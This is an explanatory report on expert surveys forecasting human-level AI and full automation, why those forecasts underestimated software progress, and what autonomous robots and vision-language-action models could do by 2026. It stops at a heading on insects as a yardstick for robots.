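Over eight years, experts' expected wait for HLMI, or machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are elapsed time, and the other 19 came from experts forecasting an earlier date. Most of that shift happened between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT was released in between, and many respondents had presumably used it before answering the second survey.

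The HLMI answers are poor evidence that AI researchers think general intelligence is far off, because the date they give is only eighteen years away. The answers about full automation are better evidence, since 2098 is beyond the working life of everyone who replied. But people mostly quote the HLMI date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and of those, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

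The December 2024 answers are also two years old, and the respondents had not seen AI agents write most of a company's code or prove open theorems. The surveys don't cover robotics well either, because AI Impacts recruits authors from six AI conferences and journals, none of which specialises in robots.

### Why "tasks" and "occupations" produced such different dates

Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of labour should become possible no later than HLMI. In 2023 the respondents put full automation 69 years later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether they really expected people to have AI that was better at everything and leave it unused for several generations. Even such a delay would not make the two dates consistent, because neither definition depends on anyone using the machines.

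The gap must come from the questions themselves, because the organisers chose at random which respondents got which questions, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. The questions differed in more than one word. Respondents who got the occupations question first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just imagined machines doing these jobs will probably give a later date than someone who hasn't. Respondents who got the tasks question had no such preliminary questions, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

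It would be a mistake to quote 2098 as the experts' date for machines that can do all physical work. If the whole gap arose because people picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not otherwise, 2098 would be a forecast about robots and 2042 a forecast about software, and the two dates would be consistent. The answers don't settle whether that is the cause, and one of the four warm-up jobs, AI researcher, is done at a computer.

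Another change in wording also moved the dates. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year when HLMI would have a given chance of being possible, and the other half for the chance that it would be possible by a given year. These are two ways of asking for the same information, yet in 2023 the people asked for a year put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away. In the raw answers that Adamczewski published, the median person in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median person in the second group gave it a 30% chance over the same period.

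The combined forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging can hide a split. If half of a group are sure that something will happen by 2100 and the other half are sure that it won't, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Adamczewski found a similar split in the answers about full automation, with a big cluster of people near 0% and another near 100% for both 2080 and 2100. Because some people kept their probabilities low for centuries, the averaged curve does not reach an 80% chance of full automation until 2843.

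Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers to both questions and take the median instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting this range rather than the middle date. He also shows that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%.

An average of two inconsistent answers is not necessarily closer to the truth than either. A researcher whose date moves by decades when the wording changes from "tasks" to "occupations" has probably not worked out a forecast. The direction of change is more informative than any of the dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same between surveys. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, the date for full automation by 66 years.

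### Newer polls, with other questions

People who think AGI is far off often cite a survey of 475 people that the AAAI ran for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers, including Brooks and Biswas, wrote the report. According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents thought that adding more computing power and data to current AI models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

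This figure measures respondents' views on the scaling claim, not on dates. What counts as a current method is also unclear. The companies have combined larger networks with a lot of trial-and-error training, longer reasoning before each answer and software that lets models work as agents. Respondents would disagree about whether this is scaling or a string of new ideas.

The AAAI's respondents were mostly academics (67%), and about a fifth were students. Many favoured older, symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, as expert systems did. Among those who answered the questions about reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That estimate now looks too high, because the models that have since proved open theorems are trained neural networks, though some use a symbolic program to check the proofs.

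The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most careful of the recent polls, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, and 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from April and May 2026. AGI here means an AI system, with or without a robot body, that is on sale to customers and beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

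The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. Assuming that it would, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century, though news stories are likely to quote it as the date by which experts expect AGI. With that chance included, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. This is a rough calculation, because the institute took the median of each answer separately.

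The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. This makes the forecast possible to grade, but could make the predicted date later if panel members are slow to be convinced. Forecasts about what a panel will think are also easy to misread. The institute had to revise its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented the answers to an earlier question of this kind.

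A small poll from October 2026 had very different results. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports their answers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Only 3.9% thought it could not be built.

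With 103 respondents, the 66% could be off by nine points through chance, and by more if people who are excited or worried about AI were more likely to reply. Even so, only a very lopsided sample could hide a majority who think that AGI on this definition is decades away. The definition is much easier to meet than LEAP's, which requires one system to beat most professionals in every office job at a limited price. That probably explains much of the difference between the two polls, and AI also improved quickly in the five months between them.

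In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of respondents said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said AGI exists or will exist within five years, at least 18% must have given both answers. These people doubt the scaling claim as much as the AAAI's respondents did, but they do not expect a long wait.

### Forecasts about software have been too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He writes about AGI for a living and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of it by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

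The largest error concerned mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, 28 years earlier, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd also thought it unlikely that AI would solve such a problem so soon, and had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

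Experts disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or higher, while another quarter put it at 30% or lower. Averages and medians hide the forecasts of the people who turn out to be right, and nobody could have known in advance which quarter to listen to.

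Experts have also underestimated AI's test scores. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming puzzles. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved five of fifteen problems, so one lucky answer would change the score by nearly seven percentage points. But luck cannot explain all of the underestimation, because a paper the institute published that September had found that forecasts were also too low on three other tests.

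The panel did little better in spring 2026, though the experts had good reason to correct for this. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete in 80% of attempts, based on how long they would take a human expert. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a new Anthropic model that scored just over three hours.

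Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points a year will expect 12% after four more years, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64%. Doubling has to slow near the top of the scale, but it is often the better guess at the bottom, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks too small to worry about.

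Some forecasts of slow change were right. Most forecasters thought that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has not. AI companies also find it easiest to improve their systems' performance on tests and theorem proving, because a computer can check the answers. A forecaster whose predicted date for a maths test was three years too late may not be wrong by the same amount about when machines will run a hospital's accounts department, where nobody has written down what a good answer is.

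Still, the errors are large and nearly all in one direction. An expert who said in 2024 that human-level AI at computer work was thirty years off was relying on the same sense of how fast AI progresses that led to the forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2054. It is reasonable to move such dates earlier, though nobody can say exactly by how much.

### Forecasts about robots have held up better when they were late

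The 2016 survey allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of work, because respondents gave dates for some tasks of each kind. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and language models could write decent ones by 2023. They expected AI to drive trucks by 2027. That date has not quite passed, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for machines that could replace truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. AI researcher was the only occupation on the list for which they gave an earlier date.

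This fits the idea that experts expect too little of software and too much of robots, but does not prove it. Of the 18 individual tasks that AI Impacts has asked about since 2016, 15 also had later dates in the newer surveys, and most of the tasks on its list need no robot. Part of the reason is that if people in 2016 expected something by 2020, people surveyed about it again in 2023 can't answer 2020, whether or not they think AI has already done it.

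Brooks has the best-known record of dated predictions about robots. On 1 January 2018 he published a list covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score it every year until 2050. He predicted that a robot able to get around just about any American home would appear as a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In mid-2026 he judged that nobody had given the demonstration yet, so by his own scoring the prediction has held so far.

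But a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because it can fail only if the thing happens too soon. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2090" would also have a perfect record today, but would have told people much less. Brooks deserves more credit than that, because he gave specific dates at a time when many companies were promising driverless cars within two or three years, and he was right that the cars would be late. We won't know whether he was too pessimistic about robots in homes until somebody builds the robot he was forecasting.

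Brooks also grades his own forecasts, and their wording leaves room for argument. A humanoid that tidies one living room by itself has not shown that it can manage "just about any" home, but it is unclear how many homes would be enough. Similarly, driverless taxis have arrived in several cities if "driverless" means only that no one is at the wheel. Brooks gives weight to the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck, and by that stricter standard the cars are not yet fully driverless. Both readings are defensible, and an independent grader might have chosen either.

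Brooks expects delays mainly because of the gap between a first success and ordinary use. A Waymo app promised him a ride home, but the car left him somewhere else, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. He argues that making something work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume the supply chains and support will need little effort.

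This argument is stronger for robots than for software. A company with enough computers can offer a better model to millions of people the same week it finishes training, but a robot maker has to manufacture every unit of a better design. Yann Riviere makes the same point in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, where professional forecasters predict employment in manual jobs. He notes that it would take a great many robots to make seven million jobs disappear. Ľuboš Saloky thinks humanoid robots are still experimental because of their cost, slow speed, energy use and poor dexterity, though he sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures. Another forecaster expects real effects soon, because these jobs are a main target for humanoid makers.

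Delays in mass production would not change the date at which HLMI or full automation of labour is reached, because one working machine of each kind would satisfy those definitions. But such delays matter a great deal to a warehouse worker deciding whether to retrain.

Some of the experts' dates show how little they distinguished between mental and physical difficulty. In 2023 Grace and colleagues plotted the four most distant milestones on a separate chart with a longer time scale: installing the wiring in a house, writing a machine learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize Problem. AI has now proved publishable theorems and seems to have solved a Millennium problem. This doesn't mean that electricians' work will soon be automated too, even though the same experts thought it similarly distant. They were wrong about mathematics because they underestimated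 trained language models, and getting better at proofs does not help a robot feed a cable through a wall it cannot see behind.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Forecasts depend heavily on who is surveyed. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people the question that Walsh later borrowed, and got a median of 2040, more than twenty years earlier than Walsh's experts. Walsh points out that 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on AGI. Attendees had the highest response rate, 64% compared with 31% overall, and gave earlier dates than the other respondents, probably because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely make a career of it.

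AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to every author it can find, paying them to take part and describing the topic vaguely in the invitation. It still heard from only 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In the 2023 survey, it found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply. They also tend to expect HLMI earlier, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable.

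A more serious gap is that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio, because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. These people see unreleased models months before anybody else. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Staff at AI companies often hold shares in them, which gives them a reason to believe that success is near. But their bosses' forecasts about software have been more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had no such stake.

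Caution can be self-interested too. Walsh wrote in 2017 that researchers should manage the public's expectations, because AI had lost funding in the past when it failed to meet them. An academic who remembers those losses risks little by forecasting a date as distant as 2065. In robotics, humanoid start-ups need investors to believe that general-purpose robots are close, while a company that sells wheeled carts to warehouses benefits if its customers think humanoids are a long way off.

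None of this shows what most roboticists now think. The 101 roboticists Walsh surveyed answered in early 2017, before anyone had trained a vision-language-action model, and most of the AI researchers who have changed their predicted dates since then do not build robots. For work done at a computer, the newest poll suggests that only a minority of AI researchers now expect a wait of decades. For physical work, there is much less reason to think that experts have been too pessimistic, and the least accurate forecasts were that self-driving vehicles would be on the road by a particular year.

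## What can the most capable robots do without human help in 2026?

By late 2026, robots could fold T-shirts in homes that were new to them, deliver takeaway meals along city streets and run 100 metres faster than any person has. But the research group Epoch AI looked that year for a robot that had cooked pasta in an ordinary kitchen and found none.

Cooking was one of 14 tasks the group assessed. For each task, the group looked at how often the best available robot succeeds, how fast it works, what it costs and whether it can handle new places and objects. The group considered only autonomous robots, which excludes most factory robots because they repeat scripted movements.

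| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater surveys |
| On trial in limited areas | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
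| Only fragments shown | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots are much better at moving around than at handling objects. A ten-centimetre error can be harmless when a robot crosses a room, but it makes a robot hand miss a glass. Warehouse picking is an exception, because the owner can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area closed to people and signals for help when it cannot handle an item. Epoch AI concluded from interviews with roboticists that warehouse robots like this succeed more than 99% of the time.

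The low ratings for cooking and furniture partly reflect strict definitions. A robot cook had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and a robot furniture builder had to assemble a product it had not seen in training. But robots were also far from managing easier versions of these tasks. In the best furniture demonstration, the robot held one kind of plank in position while a person drove all the screws.

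Laundry and tidying came closest to housework that people might pay for. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% with harder items such as jeans. Its tidying robot put clothes in baskets and made beds in homes outside its training data, though often not on the first try. Much of this evidence comes from companies' own videos and figures, so it probably shows the robots at their best.

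### How a vision-language-action model works

According to Epoch AI, all the leading companies working on the hardest of these tasks start from a broadly trained network instead of training a new one from scratch for each job. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists Figure, Unitree, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence as users of one common design, the vision-language-action model.

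A good example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that they started with Gemma 3, a Google network already trained on a huge collection of pictures and text. It has about four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A network like this can pick out a sweet potato in a photograph and describe how to cook it, but it outputs words rather than the numbers needed to control a motor.

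The team therefore added a second network, called the action expert, with 860 million parameters. It takes the first network's internal calculations as input and outputs positions for the robot's joints or grippers. The whole model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with a few frames from the preceding seconds, the current joint angles and a written instruction.

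π0.7 predicts 50 commands at a time. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so one prediction covers a second of movement. The robot follows only the first 15 or 25 of them before the model replaces the rest with a new prediction from fresh pictures. These short bursts are a compromise. A network this large is too slow to run before every single command, but a robot that followed a ten-second plan would keep pouring after the cup had fallen over. The model calculates the next burst while the arm is still finishing the last one, which keeps the movement smooth.

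The action expert starts each burst with random numbers and corrects them in five rounds, a method called flow matching. This helps because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round the left side of a mug and half round the right, a network that learned to output the average would send the hand straight into the mug. With flow matching, the random starting numbers determine which of the two routes the hand takes.

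Most of the robot training data comes from teleoperated demonstrations. To teach an earlier model a difficult new job, engineers usually fine-tuned it by recording a few more hours of demonstrations of that job and training the model further on them. This can work well because the model can already grasp, pull and lift. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with models trained for one job each, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did at least as well on nearly every task.

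π0.7 also learned from clumsy and failed attempts, which would normally teach a robot bad habits. People labelled the recordings with a quality score from one to five and marked the mistakes, and the labels also gave the length of each attempt. When the robot works, its instructions include a request for quality five and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the idea on laundry by adding worse and worse demonstrations to the training data. The model with labels kept improving, while the same model without them could get worse.

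For longer jobs, two more networks guide π0.7. One breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps, such as opening the fridge door. The other generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the step. π0.7 then has to find the movements that lead from the current view to that image, which is easier than working out what cleaning the kitchen requires.

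### Ten household challenges, at 52%

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who now works at OpenAI, published 15 challenges for humanoids, including making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and turning a sock inside out. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Three and a half months after Holson published the list, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated robots doing ten of the tasks.

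Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robot completed a task 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through. It took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. The team had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, on each task, mostly with less than nine hours of recordings. The sock task took 176 successful demonstrations.

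The result is more convincing than an ordinary company demonstration because Holson chose the tasks. But the robot had trained for each task separately, and Epoch AI noticed that it turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language network with no earlier training on robot data. It failed every task and averaged only 9% progress. A few hours of demonstrations were therefore far from enough without general robot training beforehand. Some limits were unrelated to training. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke Holson's rules.

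In January 2026 Holson published a harder set of tasks, such as making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could not find anyone who had announced a solution to any of them.

### The air fryer

Robots would be much more useful if they could do new jobs without new demonstrations. Physical Intelligence tested this ability by asking a robot running π0.7 to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company hadn't deliberately collected data for. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

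A person then talked the robot through the task with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", and it did much better. After several of these sessions, the team used the spoken instructions to train the network that breaks a job into steps. The robot could then load the air fryer without a coach about as well as it had with one, and nobody had needed to guide its arms at any point.

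It is harder to say how new the task was. The team searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related footage in a public dataset. These clips show only a small part of the job, so the robot must have combined movements it had learned elsewhere. But the person supplied the plan at first, and Ai and colleagues accept that they cannot be sure which tasks are missing from a dataset this large. They report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80% on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot.

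The best evidence of transfer comes from folding shirts. All the folding demonstrations had used small, light arms, but when the team tried π0.7 on a pair of large industrial arms, it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the large arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. π0.7 gripped the cloth differently, straight down instead of at a tilt, which suited the larger arms. The operators had to work through a robot, and people fold shirts far more easily with their own hands.

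Google DeepMind similarly builds its Gemini Robotics models from its Gemini models. Epoch AI reports that Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged and unplugged power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer, which is easier than working inside the case. It also kept working when people disturbed the robot in ways that would defeat a hand-written program. Another DeepMind robot learned to lace shoes, though it worked at about a quarter of human speed. It succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000. The sock task took far fewer demonstrations, but lacing a shoe may be harder.

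### Language models at the controls

In September 2026 researchers found that a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could control a robot arm directly. It could give the exact positions the gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models had mostly given broad instructions for another program to carry out. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm and some brushes, and it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge after five rounds. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models designed for robots. But Astra stopped for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is too slow for most jobs.

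Astra's lead depended on the choice of tests. RoboDojo's simulation has 42 tasks, and some need knowledge more than skill, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on the knowledge tasks and badly on tasks that need precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. Adding a few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

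Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine newer and older language models in November and found the same split. Each model wrote code to control a simulated Unitree humanoid with three-fingered hands. It practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep its notes, then attempted each task ten more times in rooms with a different layout and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

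All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without moving any packages in the way, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 combined attempts they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Gripping was the main weakness. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, every model that moved a box to a shelf did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms, without using the fingers. In another test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

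Results on real robots are lower. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's physical robots. Each success takes about half an hour and costs $115 in computing.

Some of that slowness is easy to fix. A group called Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, first with ordinary control software and then with software that let it send several commands at once. Successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, which is still slow for this task. With only ten attempts for each kind of software, the rise in successes could be partly luck.

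### Why robots dance better than they load a dishwasher

In February 2026, humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts on the Spring Festival television gala, spinning, jumping and doing backflips in time with human performers. A year earlier, the robots in the show had walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. In August, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds.

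These robots were not under remote control. Their skill comes mostly from reinforcement learning in simulation, which suits walking and acrobatics unusually well. The surroundings are simple because "the floor doesn't do anything," as the robot maker Brian Machado told Understanding AI. Engineers also know the weight of each limb and the strength of each motor, because they designed them.

Thousands of simulated copies of a robot can practise at once. A computer can easily score each one by checking whether its body is upright and how closely its joints follow a recording of a human dancer. Engineers also vary the friction, weights and motor delays from one copy to the next. A policy that works across the whole range of these values will usually work on the real robot, since the real values should lie within that range.

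It fails when real conditions fall outside that range. Understanding Robots reports that Fauna Robotics, which Amazon now owns, had a robot that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a very rough carpet, so the company bought a lot of carpets.

Handling objects is much harder to simulate than dancing or a backflip, because a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a hand lifts them, and no general formula covers all three. A dancing robot's routine is also set in advance. A backflip is therefore good evidence that a robot has strong motors and good balance, but almost no evidence about whether it could unpack the shopping.

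Football is less predictable than dancing because nobody can choreograph the other team. Robots at RoboCup play without human control, so a humanoid has to find the ball and stay on its feet when another player bumps into it. Simulated practice has helped with falling, as Biswas said. But football requires little use of the hands, so playing it well is little evidence that a robot could do laundry.

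### How to read a demonstration video

The most important thing to find out about a robot demonstration is whether a person was controlling the robot. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks to guests at an event in October 2024, and Understanding AI thinks it is fairly clear that hidden operators were controlling them. A video of a remotely controlled robot shows that its motors and hands can do the job, but it gives no evidence that its software can. If a company doesn't say its robot was autonomous, viewers should assume it was not.

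A robot that acts autonomously may also have practised in the same room with the same objects. Even a change in lighting used to make some demonstrations fail. At a trade show in March 2026, roboticists admired a robot from the company Generalist that put a phone in its box and took it out again, because Generalist had prepared it in a few days and had not trained it in the exhibition hall.

Edited videos can make robots look more reliable and faster than they are. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one clean run in four tries, and the company can post only that run. Many videos are also sped up, sometimes tenfold, so it helps to check the corner for a label. An hour of uncut footage is much better evidence. Figure published such a video of its humanoid robot sorting parcels, and Epoch AI used it to estimate that the robot was about four times slower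 than an average worker. Figure claimed 95% accuracy.

People may also do part of the work before the robot starts. In films of Zippy, a pair of robot arms that cooks meat for professional chefs, someone has already peeled and cut the ingredients.

### Paid work and trials

Most robots in commercial use do one job. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers for the clothing chain Gap, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Small wheeled robots deliver meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan. Self-driving trucks haul ore in remote mines, and underwater robots inspect pipes and cables. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Towels are nearly identical, though, and the robots have not done paid work folding the mix of clothes in a family's laundry.

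Vision-language-action models have also begun to work outside the laboratory. In Utah, the company Actor uses a Physical Intelligence model in a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes this as a real commercial deployment. Physical Intelligence runs most of its customers' models on its own computers, and some customers have had trouble with the network connection.

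In two earlier trials, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a laundry robot at a working cleaner's ran autonomously 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The laundry figure is good for a robot in a real business, but a person controlled it for nearly five minutes of every hour, so somebody has to be available all day.

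Models that anyone can download did far worse in an independent test. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) reports that the organisers of the PhAIL benchmark ran four of them on the same robot arm in April 2026, and the best moved objects at 5% of the human rate. It needed help about every four minutes. The warehouse robot had a newer model and a company working to make that one job succeed, which probably explains much of the difference.

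Humanoids do an even narrower range of work. Much of their work for customers is moving fairly rigid items, turning parcels, packing boxes or folding clothes. In May a writer for Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot said newer versions were twice as fast and could learn a new product in five minutes. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. That would be impressive if true, because the connectors hang from floppy cables, which are difficult for robots to handle.

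Other uses are still being tested. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported that the security company Asylon would test Agility's humanoid, Digit, on aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base under an 18-month contract. 1X planned to put its Neo humanoid into homes by the end of the year, but told the *Wall Street Journal* that families with young children could not take part.

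Investors are paying for what they expect robots to do later. In October, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that Physical Intelligence hoped to raise at least $1 billion.

### The case that progress is fast

Holson cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six after seeing how quickly Physical Intelligence got through his challenges, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. He still expects it to take a long time to get from a laboratory video to a product. But his change of mind deserves more weight than a start-up's optimism, because he wrote the tests and knew why they were hard.

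Robots also seem to need fewer examples to learn a task. In late 2025, learning to turn a sock inside out took 176 demonstrations. By August 2026, Generalist said its latest model could learn a new task from one, and Skild AI soon said its model could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. These are the companies' own claims, and a task learned from one example may be similar to something the robot has already practised. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues that once a model can recombine its skills, its abilities grow "more than linearly" with the data (quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*). Even if he is right, there may not be enough data to give robots general-purpose ability.

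Playground rates robot policies much as chess federations rate players. Its baseline is π0, the best policy it had rated in October 2024. In the year to August 2026, the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 on the same test grew by a factor of 2.4. In the next three months they grew by a factor of more than nine, to about 100 to one. The increase in odds does not mean that robots became nine times more capable, because a chess player can beat a beginner every time and still be mediocre.

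A simpler measure, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, also jumped. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, it found that this share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in the next three months.

Most of the recent gain came from two language models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, while models designed for robots continued to improve at the slower rate. Both language models are better at controlling robots than their coding scores would predict, and Playground suspects that their makers have begun to train them for it. If so, three months of data are not enough to show whether the jump is a one-off gain from work that nobody had bothered to do before or the start of a much faster trend.

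Playground projects that if progress continues at the pace since September, the top system will complete about nine in ten of RoboDojo's hardest physical tasks by late 2027, taking around three minutes and costing $12 per task. If progress continues at the pace of the past two years, it projects that the top system will complete about a quarter of them.

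## Why did robot builders choose the insect as a yardstick?

Robot builders began measuring their machines against insects for two independent reasons. Brooks argued in the 1980s that most of the difficult part of evolution was over by the time insects appeared, so anyone who wanted to build intelligence should build an insect first. Hans Moravec, who had programmed the Stanford Cart, wanted to explain why robots performed so badly. He compared the computing power of robots and animals and concluded that the robots of his day were at about the level of an insect.

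### Three billion years before the first insect

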